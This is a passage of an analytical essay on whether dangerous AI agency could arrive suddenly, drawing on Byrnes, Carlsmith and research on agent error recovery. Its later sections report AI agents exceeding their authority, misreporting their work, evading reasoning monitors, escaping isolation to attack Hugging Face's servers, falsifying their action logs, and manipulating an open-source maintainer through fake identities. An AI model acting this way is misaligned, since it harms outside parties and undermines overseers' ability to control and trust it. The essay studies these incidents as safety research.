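Someone can therefore accept a lag in alignment without accepting a sudden turn. Suppose each year's model is slightly more capable than the last and slightly less likely to stop when told. No year brings a jump, yet after enough years the developers have a very capable system that they can't control. A system might also become a general planner over a weekend and still do what its users ask, because its goal of helping them was robust and it now understands better what they want. Such a system would have crossed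 a threshold in agency without taking a sharp left turn.

People often use "sharp left turn" to mean only that alignment lags behind capabilities. The Alignment Forum's short definition of the term mentions capabilities generalising while alignment fails to, but not how quickly. An argument that alignment will fall behind may be a good reason to worry about AI without being a reason to expect a threshold.

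### Byrnes on open-ended learning

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works from neuroscience, offers a version that is more precise about what changes. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. He calls this autonomous learning and thinks it has three ingredients: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that new ideas can build on old ones.

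AI can already learn from its own ideas where something outside the system can check them perfectly. AlphaZero had a built-in simulator that determined who had won each game. In mathematics, the program Lean can check whether a formal proof is correct, so an AI can search for proofs and learn from those that pass. But people developed mathematics without Lean, by relying on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Discernment improves with practice, and it also works in law, military strategy and running a business, where there is no equivalent of Lean.

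Byrnes grants that language models have some discernment, since they often notice their own errors while reasoning. But when he wrote, they had no way to make the corrections last, as a person can by dropping a mistaken belief for good. Byrnes takes the sharp left turn to be the transition from systems that can't do open-ended autonomous learning to systems that can do it in any field.

AI has since gone further in mathematics. Byrnes wrote that no AI had yet autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. This is impressive, but Byrnes had already named mathematics as the field where he thought AI could progress without general discernment, so he didn't invent the exception to explain away the result.

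Byrnes's version is also easier to test than Soares's. Researchers could leave an AI running for months in a field without an answer checker, give it no new training or data from people, and see whether it keeps improving or levels off. A system that kept improving across many such fields would have the capability Byrnes describes.

Byrnes would bet on the sharp left turn being more gradual than a single training run, and mentions that it might take a couple of years, which he cynically expects people to waste. When a commenter argued that capabilities would probably grow smoothly as developers added computing power, Byrnes answered that he had a different kind of progress in mind. Language models had improved because people gave them more layers, more data and better training methods, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with much the same brains.

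The commenter's point still matters for safety. If each model is only about 10% more capable than the one before, methods that controlled the old model will probably work on the new one, and developers can fix any that don't. A turn that takes two years allows time for several such rounds. Byrnes replies that the turn hasn't begun, so nobody can learn from earlier models how those rounds would go.

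### Whether alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope have argued the opposite of Soares's claim. In Byrnes's summary, they hold that alignment is likely to generalise further than capability, because it is usually much easier to know what one wants than to know how to get it. For example, Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against anyone making one. An AI that learned his preferences could apply them to plagues that neither of them knew how to make. If it was unsure, it could ask him or act cautiously.

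Byrnes thinks the disagreement is partly about how closely people will supervise the AI. Millidge and Pope's argument works well if a system is robustly motivated to help and someone is there to answer its questions. Soares worries about a system that works alone for a long time and keeps discovering options that nobody considered during training.

To illustrate the second case, Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to leave many descendants, so she gives them a taste for sugar, an interest in exploring and a desire for company. She tests them in the Africa of that time and is satisfied. When she returns today, the drives still work as she built them, but people now satisfy them with ice cream and video games, and have invented contraception. People have changed their own surroundings, and the drives serve her purpose less well in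 the new ones.

Byrnes considers several hopes that rest on people supervising AI much more closely than Ev supervised humans. One is that people will take part in every round of discovery and judge each new option as it appears. People use AI this way now, and Byrnes is happy with that, but he says it works because the systems can't yet select and accumulate ideas by themselves. He also thinks a plan to have AI do alignment research ten times faster is circular, because such AI would already have gone through the transition that the research is supposed to make safe.

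Another hope is that an AI will apply its full inventiveness to the task without using any of it to reinterpret its own motives. Soares has argued elsewhere that such an AI must think about its own thinking, and that this leads to trouble. Byrnes isn't sure. He thinks the outcome is neither fine by default nor doomed, and he would want to know how the system learned before forming a strong opinion.

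This reconciliation seems largely right, and it makes the dispute about particular uses of AI rather than AI in general. A coding assistant that checks in every few minutes is close to the situation Millidge and Pope describe, while an AI that runs a company for a year is much closer to Ev's.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, provides some evidence of a lag. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, internal tests showed that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It would sometimes continue without asking permission, or use outside tools when that was unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety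 concerns* that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

The model had also improved in a closely related way: it was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. This looks a little like a small-scale version of Soares's argument, since persistence helps with almost any objective and here it came with weaker restraint. But there may be a more ordinary explanation, such as training that rewarded finishing work more reliably than asking first. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

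The previous step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to the more capable GPT-6 Astra, had brought an improvement on OpenAI's own test. The company tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards added for public use, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Whether alignment kept pace with capability between the two models therefore depends on the test.

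OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier model (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). When a user's intent is unclear, the new model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. In a system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

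None of this resembles a sudden turn. Jain described a model that overstepped its instructions, not one that had unexpectedly mastered new fields, and OpenAI found the problem before release. The gain in capability also seems to have been modest. ASCII.jp reported that in OpenAI's own results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, even the later GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by only 5.2 points.

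However, the similar alignment scores may be too reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that such evaluations become more misleading over time, so a model that only matches its predecessor's score is falling behind. If he is right, alignment is falling behind gradually, and explaining this does not require a sudden turn.

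## Error recovery as a threshold for unlimited task length

People finish projects that take years, despite making mistakes nearly every day, because they usually notice and fix a mistake before much else depends on it. According to the error-recovery version of the threshold claim, an AI agent could do the same once it repaired its mistakes faster than they did damage. An agent that now manages a day's work could then manage a year's by getting slightly better at checking its work.

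Whether that could happen depends partly on arithmetic. Some kinds of repair produce a threshold, while others produce only steady growth.

### A constant chance of failure

The simplest explanation of why long tasks are hard includes no repair at all. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each AI agent has a roughly constant hazard rate, which is the chance that a run that has gone well so far fails for good in the next step. If the hazard is *h* per step, the chance of surviving *n* steps is approximately

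*S*(*n*) = e^(−*hn*)

and this falls to one half at

*n* = ln 2 / *h*

An agent with a hazard of 0.01 per step therefore has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. Its 80% horizon is 0.32 of that length (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. As with a radioactive atom, past survival does not change the hazard, so an agent that has got through 69 steps has an even chance of getting through the next 69.

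Ord measured task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. He used the model to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday. His curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

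People's success rates fell more slowly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed parts of a task. He also pointed out that a mixture of more and less able people would produce the same pattern.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If every step carries a fixed risk of a fatal error, a long enough task will almost certainly fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* but were more hopeful, because raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% doubles the horizon from 34 steps to 69. Both conclusions follow if agents never repair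 their errors.

### Repairing a share of the errors

The models from here on are illustrations, with rates chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose an agent makes errors at a rate *p* of 0.01 per step and repairs a share *r* of them, and any error it fails to repair ruins the task. Its hazard is then

*h* = *p*(1 − *r*)

The 50% horizon is 69 steps if the agent repairs none of its errors, 693 if it repairs 90% of them, and 6,931 if it repairs 99%. These gains are large, but they show no threshold, because the horizon stays finite unless the agent repairs every error.

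Progress of this kind could still look like a threshold to an outside observer. If the share of errors that models repair started at 80% and rose by five percentage points with each new model, the horizon would grow from 347 steps to 462, 693 and then 1,386, and the next model would have no limit. A forecaster who extended that series would predict that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially and become infinite on a specific date.

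But the last five points would have to include the rarest and subtlest errors. If each new model instead halved the share of errors it failed to repair, the horizon would double each time. This seems more likely, because developers tend to fix common failures first and find the remaining ones harder to fix. So an accelerating horizon needn't mean that a limit is about to disappear.

### Errors that breed

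A true threshold appears if errors can multiply. For example, a coding agent that misunderstands a date format while writing one file may build other files with the same fault on top of it until it fixes the misunderstanding. If each unfixed error produces new errors at a rate *b* per step, and the agent fixes each unfixed error at a rate *c*, then an error produces *b*/*c* further errors on average before the agent fixes it.

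This is the multiplication factor that Yudkowsky's comparison to a nuclear chain reaction lacked when applied to agency, although here the agent becomes capable when the reaction dies out. Let *q* be the chance that one error and everything descended from it eventually disappear. The next thing to happen is either a fix, with probability *c*/(*b* + *c*), or a new error, in which case both errors have to die out. This gives

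*q* = *c*/(*b* + *c*) + [*b*/(*b* + *c*)]*q*²

which has the solutions *q* = 1 and *q* = *c*/*b*. When *c* is less than *b*, the smaller solution applies, so the chance that an error runs away is 1 − *c*/*b*. Once *c* reaches *b*, every outbreak eventually ends. If a runaway counts as failure, the hazard is *p*(1 − *c*/*b*).

In the table, *p* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.10. The last column adds unrecoverable errors at a rate of 0.0005 per step.

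| Fixing rate *c* | Chance that an error runs away | 50% horizon (steps) | 50% horizon with unrecoverable errors (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 69 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 139 | 126 |
| 0.09 | 10% | 693 | 462 |
| 0.10 or more | 0% | Unlimited | 1,386 |

If there are no unrecoverable errors, a small increase in the fixing rate, from 0.09 to 0.10, removes the agent's 693-step limit. At a fixing rate of 0.11, a very long task would still end with at least one unfixed error about 21% of the time, but that figure would no longer grow with task length.

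Unrecoverable errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential message to the wrong person, limit an agent's horizon however well it fixes its other errors. If they occur at a rate of 0.0005 per step, the horizon can't exceed about 1,386 steps (ln 2 / 0.0005), and the same improvement in fixing only triples it. Errors that the agent never notices have much the same effect. If it failed to notice one in twenty of its errors, those alone would occur at 0.0005 per step.

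### Do agents become safer as they go?

The record of which tasks agents complete might show which of these models is closest to the truth. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after seeing a new analysis of METR's results. The analysis used a Weibull curve,

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*s*)^*k*]

where *t* is the length of the task, *s* sets the timescale and *k* describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

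A falling hazard would make very long tasks more feasible, because an agent would become less likely to fail at any given moment the longer it had gone without failing. But Ord also noted that *k* had changed little as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in the task, but there was no sign that their success was starting to decline in the way people's does.

The conclusion that hazards fall may be mistaken. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this shape can't show whether any individual run becomes safer. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. An agent would complete 64% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would then imply 3% for eight-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 22%, nearly all of them easy ones. The hazard would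 appear to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Zhao avoids the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, doing a one-hour task twice exposes an agent to the same total risk as doing a two-hour task of the same kind once. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of the two-hour task is riskier than the first, so the agent should succeed at both one-hour runs more often than at the two-hour task.

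When Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data, none of the main analyses found a model whose hazard clearly fell. In the older release, based on runs that METR had started at different times, the hazard seemed to rise for all five of the most capable models. In the newer release, it seemed to rise for only three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison, and for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

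This is a single-author preprint, and its method relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In particular, it assumes that an eight-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If long tasks are also harder for AI per hour of human work, the hazard will seem to rise even if errors don't build up. So METR's results are compatible with accumulating errors, and they give no good reason to think that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. They can't show how close any agent is to a threshold in error repair, because that requires examining the errors.

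### Whether past errors cause new ones

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the chance that the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

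The researchers then rewrote each model's record of its earlier answers to include a chosen share of mistakes. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more mistakes. The researchers marked an answer as correct if the model had added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the planted mistakes didn't directly lower the score. Sinha and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models coped better with a long record but not with a faulty one, and even models with more than 200 billion parameters became less accurate as the share of planted mistakes grew.

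Versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they may have avoided the influence of their mistakes by ignoring them. Telling ordinary models to check their answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from affecting later answers.

So developers can remove at least one way in which errors cause more errors. But ignoring a mistake doesn't repair it. In the running-total task, one wrong sum makes every later total wrong, even if the model adds correctly from then on. If an agent's errors neither cause new ones nor get fixed, its hazard is constant again, and its horizon in the example above is 69 steps. In real work, errors can also spread through the agent's surroundings. An agent that reasons afresh at every step will still go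 wrong if each step starts from a faulty file.

Some longer experiments do appear to contain runaways. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely got out. The collapses had no clear connection with the model's context filling up. This is roughly what the error-breeding model predicts below its threshold, where most outbreaks die out and a few take over. Chen and colleagues conclude that independent errors are a useful starting assumption, not an established law, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what sets off a collapse.

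### How often agents repair their mistakes

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of repairs, based on 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725 without outside help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the mistake at the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site and carried on.

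On the tasks where all three compared models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. The median repair took two steps for each model, although some repairs took dozens.

In the simple repair model, that difference would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.6. Sonnet 4.5 also made fewer errors, averaging about one per run across all the desktop tasks, compared with 1.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It left about a third as many errors unrepaired per run, and avoiding errors contributed slightly more to that reduction than repairing them did. Two models are too few to show the shape of a trend, but so far this looks like ordinary progress in both avoiding and repairing errors.

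Agents gained little from repairing only some of their errors. Duan and colleagues found that, in runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. This fits the assumption that one unrepaired error can ruin a task. It may also reflect differences between tasks, since an easy task makes both repair and completion more likely.

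Agents showed some sign of learning within a run. After repairing one error, an agent repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. If repairing one error makes the next repair easier, the repair rate could rise during a task, which would help with long tasks. But the types of error that recur in a run may simply be easier to repair.

Small models do much worse. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) found that Qwen3-8B made errors on 19.5% of its steps in two tests of tool use and recovered from 18.7% of those errors. They then trained agents to recover by returning them to a point where a run was going badly, giving them a hint about what to reconsider, and rewarding them if they then did better. The final training text omits the hint, so the agent has to learn to recover without it. This improved average performance on both tests. Developers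 can therefore train recovery directly instead of waiting for it to emerge from greater general ability, and it could improve quickly if they put more effort into it.

### Errors that nothing signals

An agent can deliberately repair an error only if it notices that something is wrong, which is much easier when the environment returns an error message. In *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 agents with the same harness played a survival game for seven hours. Every agent that began to starve eventually found food, and every agent that tried to build a house on unsuitable ground eventually found a suitable place, in one case after 468 rejections.

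The same agents often left things out when no message prompted them. Twelve of the 14 filled at most two of their five equipment slots. Five finished all 37 pieces of a house, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on without fitting a lock to the door. The lock required two units of wood and one of stone, and the game's guide described it on the same page as the house. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents thought the job was done when the piece counter reached 37 out of 37.

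Each agent played only once. Leaving out the lock also may not have been an error, since the researchers had told the agents to read the guide and play, and an agent might reasonably have preferred to do something else. But the contrast fits what METR's researchers saw when they read failed runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that agents had become better at adapting to mistakes but still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information.

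Error recovery is difficult partly because models are bad at noticing errors in their own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models tested left errors in their own output uncorrected but could catch errors that someone else presented. They were also much more likely to produce words that signal a correction when the error came from outside. Inserting such a word, for example "But" or "However", into a model's own output could set off a correction, so the models already had the ability to correct themselves.

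This is probably the best empirical reason to expect a jump in repair. If a model already has an ability that it rarely uses, a small change in training could suddenly make it use that ability much more. Training models to reason at length may already have had some of this effect, since such models often stop and reconsider.

But a model that notices an error doesn't always fix it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% but corrected 29.1%, presumably because answering again can fix a mistake the model never identified. The strongest model tested, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%.

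That last result seems to count against the threshold view, but a strong model has already avoided the easy errors, so those that remain are probably hard to correct. The model also got only six answers in every hundred wrong, so the percentage may rest on few cases. Still, the result shows that a model can become more accurate without coming any closer to correcting all its errors, and an unlimited horizon would require very thorough correction.

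Trying to correct errors can also introduce new ones. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) analyzes a model that repeatedly reconsiders the same question. Suppose each round corrects 30% of wrong answers but spoils 5% of right ones. Accuracy then settles at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%, regardless of how good the first answers were. It reaches 100% only if the model never spoils a right answer, which would require a perfect way of checking answers.

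Agents can fail to finish a task even when the work of detecting their errors is largely done for them. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements. After every submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed to meet. The seven models tested still completed between 28.0% and 73.2% of the assignments. Agents that could only continue from their current state were the first to stop making progress. Agents did better when the harness let them go back to an earlier point, restored their files, and kept notes on what had gone wrong.

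So some errors that an agent can't repair by itself become repairable with better software around the agent. But the harness could restore only the files in the agent's workspace, and could not undo a network request or a change to an outside service. Many of the months-long jobs people want agents to do consist largely of such actions.

Undetected errors are therefore probably the main limit where feedback is poor, but not everywhere. When an agent knows what is wrong and still fails, the limit is its ability to fix the problem or undo the damage. If an agent did start fixing errors faster than they caused new ones, its horizon might jump, but only as far as its undetected and irreversible errors allowed. Software projects with thorough tests and saved versions have relatively few such errors, so a jump there could be large. An agent running a business or a laboratory would need a separate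 check for each kind of hidden error and a separate precaution for each irreversible action, so its horizon would more likely grow gradually as people and agents added them.

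## Dangerous agency as a conjunction of several abilities

An agent that repaired all its mistakes could work for years and still be harmless if it only worked on crossword puzzles. To threaten people's control over the world, it would need several other abilities. According to the conjunction version of the threshold claim, the danger rises sharply once a system gains the last of them.

Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy drew up an influential list of these abilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He argues in six steps that AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He first put the chance of this at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% a year later. The list is part of the first step, which describes the kind of system that would be dangerous.

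### Carlsmith's three properties

Advanced capability means a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means this model is good enough to show what gaining or keeping power would achieve. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

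A system without advanced capability might try to gain power, but people could stop it. A system that doesn't plan might know a lot about coups and never act on that knowledge. Carlsmith doesn't count a language model as a planner merely because it writes an excellent business plan on request, since it isn't choosing its words in order to make the business succeed. A planner without strategic awareness can't recognize that power would help it achieve its goals. AlphaGo plans very well, but its model covers only the Go board, not the people who could switch it off.

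The properties also have to be connected. Carlsmith says that even if a model like GPT-3 understood power well, it would be strategically aware only if it used that understanding in making plans. So a system could already understand power and be able to plan, and lack only the link between the two.

People could supply that link themselves. Carlsmith imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several AI systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of them is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they form a strategically aware planner.

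Carlsmith doesn't claim that any of this will happen suddenly, though others can infer a threshold from his list. He says that he focuses less than some writers on a very rapid rise in capability, that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and that he doubts any single level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

### Two natural additions

Carlsmith explicitly doesn't assume that a system's objectives are long-term or that it plans continuously. A system that plans only when given a task, and stops when the task is done, can have all three properties. But gaining power usually takes a long time, and most of the benefit comes later. An agent that loses track of its work after an hour can't carry out a year-long plan, however well it understands what the plan would achieve. The ability to work over long periods is therefore a natural fourth item, and it depends heavily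 on the ability to recover from errors.

This ability is different from caring about the distant future. An agent might work on one bug for a month and want nothing beyond fixing it. It would have some reason to acquire whatever helped, such as more computing power, but little reason to keep it once the bug was fixed.

Another candidate is situational awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs it with Carlsmith's strategic awareness and defines it as a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. A system could have either kind of awareness without the other. If it understood power perfectly but mistook every test for the real world, it would probably reveal its intentions the first time a tester gave it an opportunity. It might instead recognise every test but not know what to do with power.

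### How the abilities fail together

With these additions there are five abilities. Suppose that a plan to gain power succeeds only if all five work, that each works half the time, and that they fail independently. The plan then succeeds 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%. If each ability works 90% of the time, the plan succeeds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. Making each ability 1.8 times as reliable therefore makes the plan about 19 times as likely to succeed.

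Suppose instead that all five abilities succeed or fail together because they depend on one thing, such as whether the agent has understood its instructions. The plan's chance of success is then the same as that of any one ability, so it rises from 50% to 90%.

| Reliability of each ability | Success if failures are independent | Success if failures coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 60% | 8% | 60% |
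| 70% | 17% | 70% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% |

How sharp the rise looks depends on whether the abilities fail in the same attempts, which is a separate question from whether they improve at the same time. Better training could make all five more reliable in every new model while their failures within any one attempt remained unrelated, and that would produce the steep rise in the middle column. To find out whether the failures are related, researchers would need to check whether individual attempts with memory failures also tend to have planning failures.

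Even in the steep column, success rises without a jump. If each new model made every ability ten percentage points more reliable, success would climb from 3% to 59% over four releases, with intermediate values along the way. A jump requires the last ability to improve suddenly. If four abilities already work 95% of the time and the fifth goes from 10% to 90%, success goes from 8% to 73%, but only as fast as the fifth ability improves. Success can therefore stay low through years of progress in the other four abilities and then jump when the last one does, but combining the abilities doesn't itself create the jump.

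### Whether partial sets would give warning

People who expect continuous progress can reply that systems with only some of the abilities are already common and useful. Carlsmith's strongest reason for expecting dangerous systems is that planning and strategic awareness would help with so many jobs, including running a business or designing experiments. If so, developers also have good reason to sell systems that have only some of the abilities. Those systems will misbehave in more limited ways, and people will have a chance to respond.

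How much warning people get depends on what they measure. If each of five abilities works half the time and failures are independent, someone who watched 20 complete attempts would probably see no successes. Testing the abilities separately would show that each works half the time, and the tester could then calculate how often complete attempts would succeed if the abilities improved.

One of these abilities may also appear before anyone has tested for it. Carlsmith points out that training on large amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. He also thinks planning might appear in a system trained for something else, perhaps without its developers being able to tell. But he is cautious about predicting which abilities a task requires, and says people have often been wrong to infer that AI will need an ability for a task because humans use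 it. The set of abilities that dangerous agency requires might therefore be smaller than five, or include one that nobody has listed.

### Measuring strategic and situational awareness

Testing a model for strategic awareness, as Carlsmith defines it, requires two kinds of measurement. A tester can ask the model what would happen if it had more computing power and compare its answer with a person's. Current language models can discuss such questions at length, but a good answer doesn't show that the model would use the same knowledge when deciding what to do. To find that out, the tester has to observe how the model acts.

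Situational awareness is somewhat easier to measure, because models that reason in writing sometimes remark that they seem to be in a test. But the increase from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is only one step between related models, and counting these remarks misses any suspicion a model doesn't write down.

Two incidents in July 2026 provide evidence about how agents use what they know. In both, agents acted for days in ways nobody had planned, and investigators could read records of the agents' actions.

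### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the run as routine testing of a research model's hacking ability. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way, so many agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks.

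METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

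The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours. But they had read the research paper describing the test, and they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained those answers and fail any agent that had cheated. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the answers they had.

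METR looked at the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 in helping other agents. METR didn't check these classifications in detail, and it had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. That model had taken part in the attack, so METR couldn't rule out a misleading analysis.

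The agents clearly had some of the abilities on the list. They were good at hacking, they planned, and they kept projects going for days by dividing up the work and passing notes to successors. One agent that was running out of its allowance handed its research to a new agent with the same task, and the new agent then assigned work to hundreds of others.

Their situational awareness was mixed. They knew they were in a test, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. But they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. They also tried to falsify the record of their actions but apparently paid no attention to their written reasoning, where a scorer with full access could have seen what they were doing.

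Evidence of strategic awareness is weaker. Some agents sought access because it might be useful later, which is a small version of the reasoning Carlsmith worries about. But METR found that many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something interesting. Agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, but METR couldn't tell whether they used it for anything. After Hugging Face locked them out, one agent decided that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover.

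The agents also did not treat people as opponents, which would have suggested that they understood who could stop them. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from humans. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

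METR covered events only up to 13 July. OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its own infrastructure over the following six days, so their later behaviour may have been more strategic.

### How sharing changes the arithmetic

The five-ability example assumes that one agent has to get everything right in one attempt. The agents at Hugging Face could share their successes. One found working login details and posted them, and others used them to go further. Suppose a plan has five parts, ten agents try each part, each agent succeeds half the time, and one success is enough for everyone. The group then completes each part 99.9% of the time and all five parts 99.5% of the time, compared with 3% for a single agent.

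METR thought that agents working together reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A communication channel, like a better harness, can therefore greatly increase effective capability in one step.

But the calculation assumes that the ten agents fail independently, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes. METR attributes about 95% of the activity to a single internal model. Its copies had the same false belief about the scorer, and discussing it did not correct it. Working together would help much less if every copy lacked the same ability.

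### Fake identities in the British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the total overstates how often agents independently decided to take such actions.

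That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

This agent showed more strategic awareness than most of the agents at Hugging Face seem to have shown. It identified a person who could approve its code, worked out what might persuade them, and tried to hide what it had done. But AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and the evidence so far is mixed. If the agent took them for characters in an exercise, its behaviour shows skill at manipulation but poor situational awareness.

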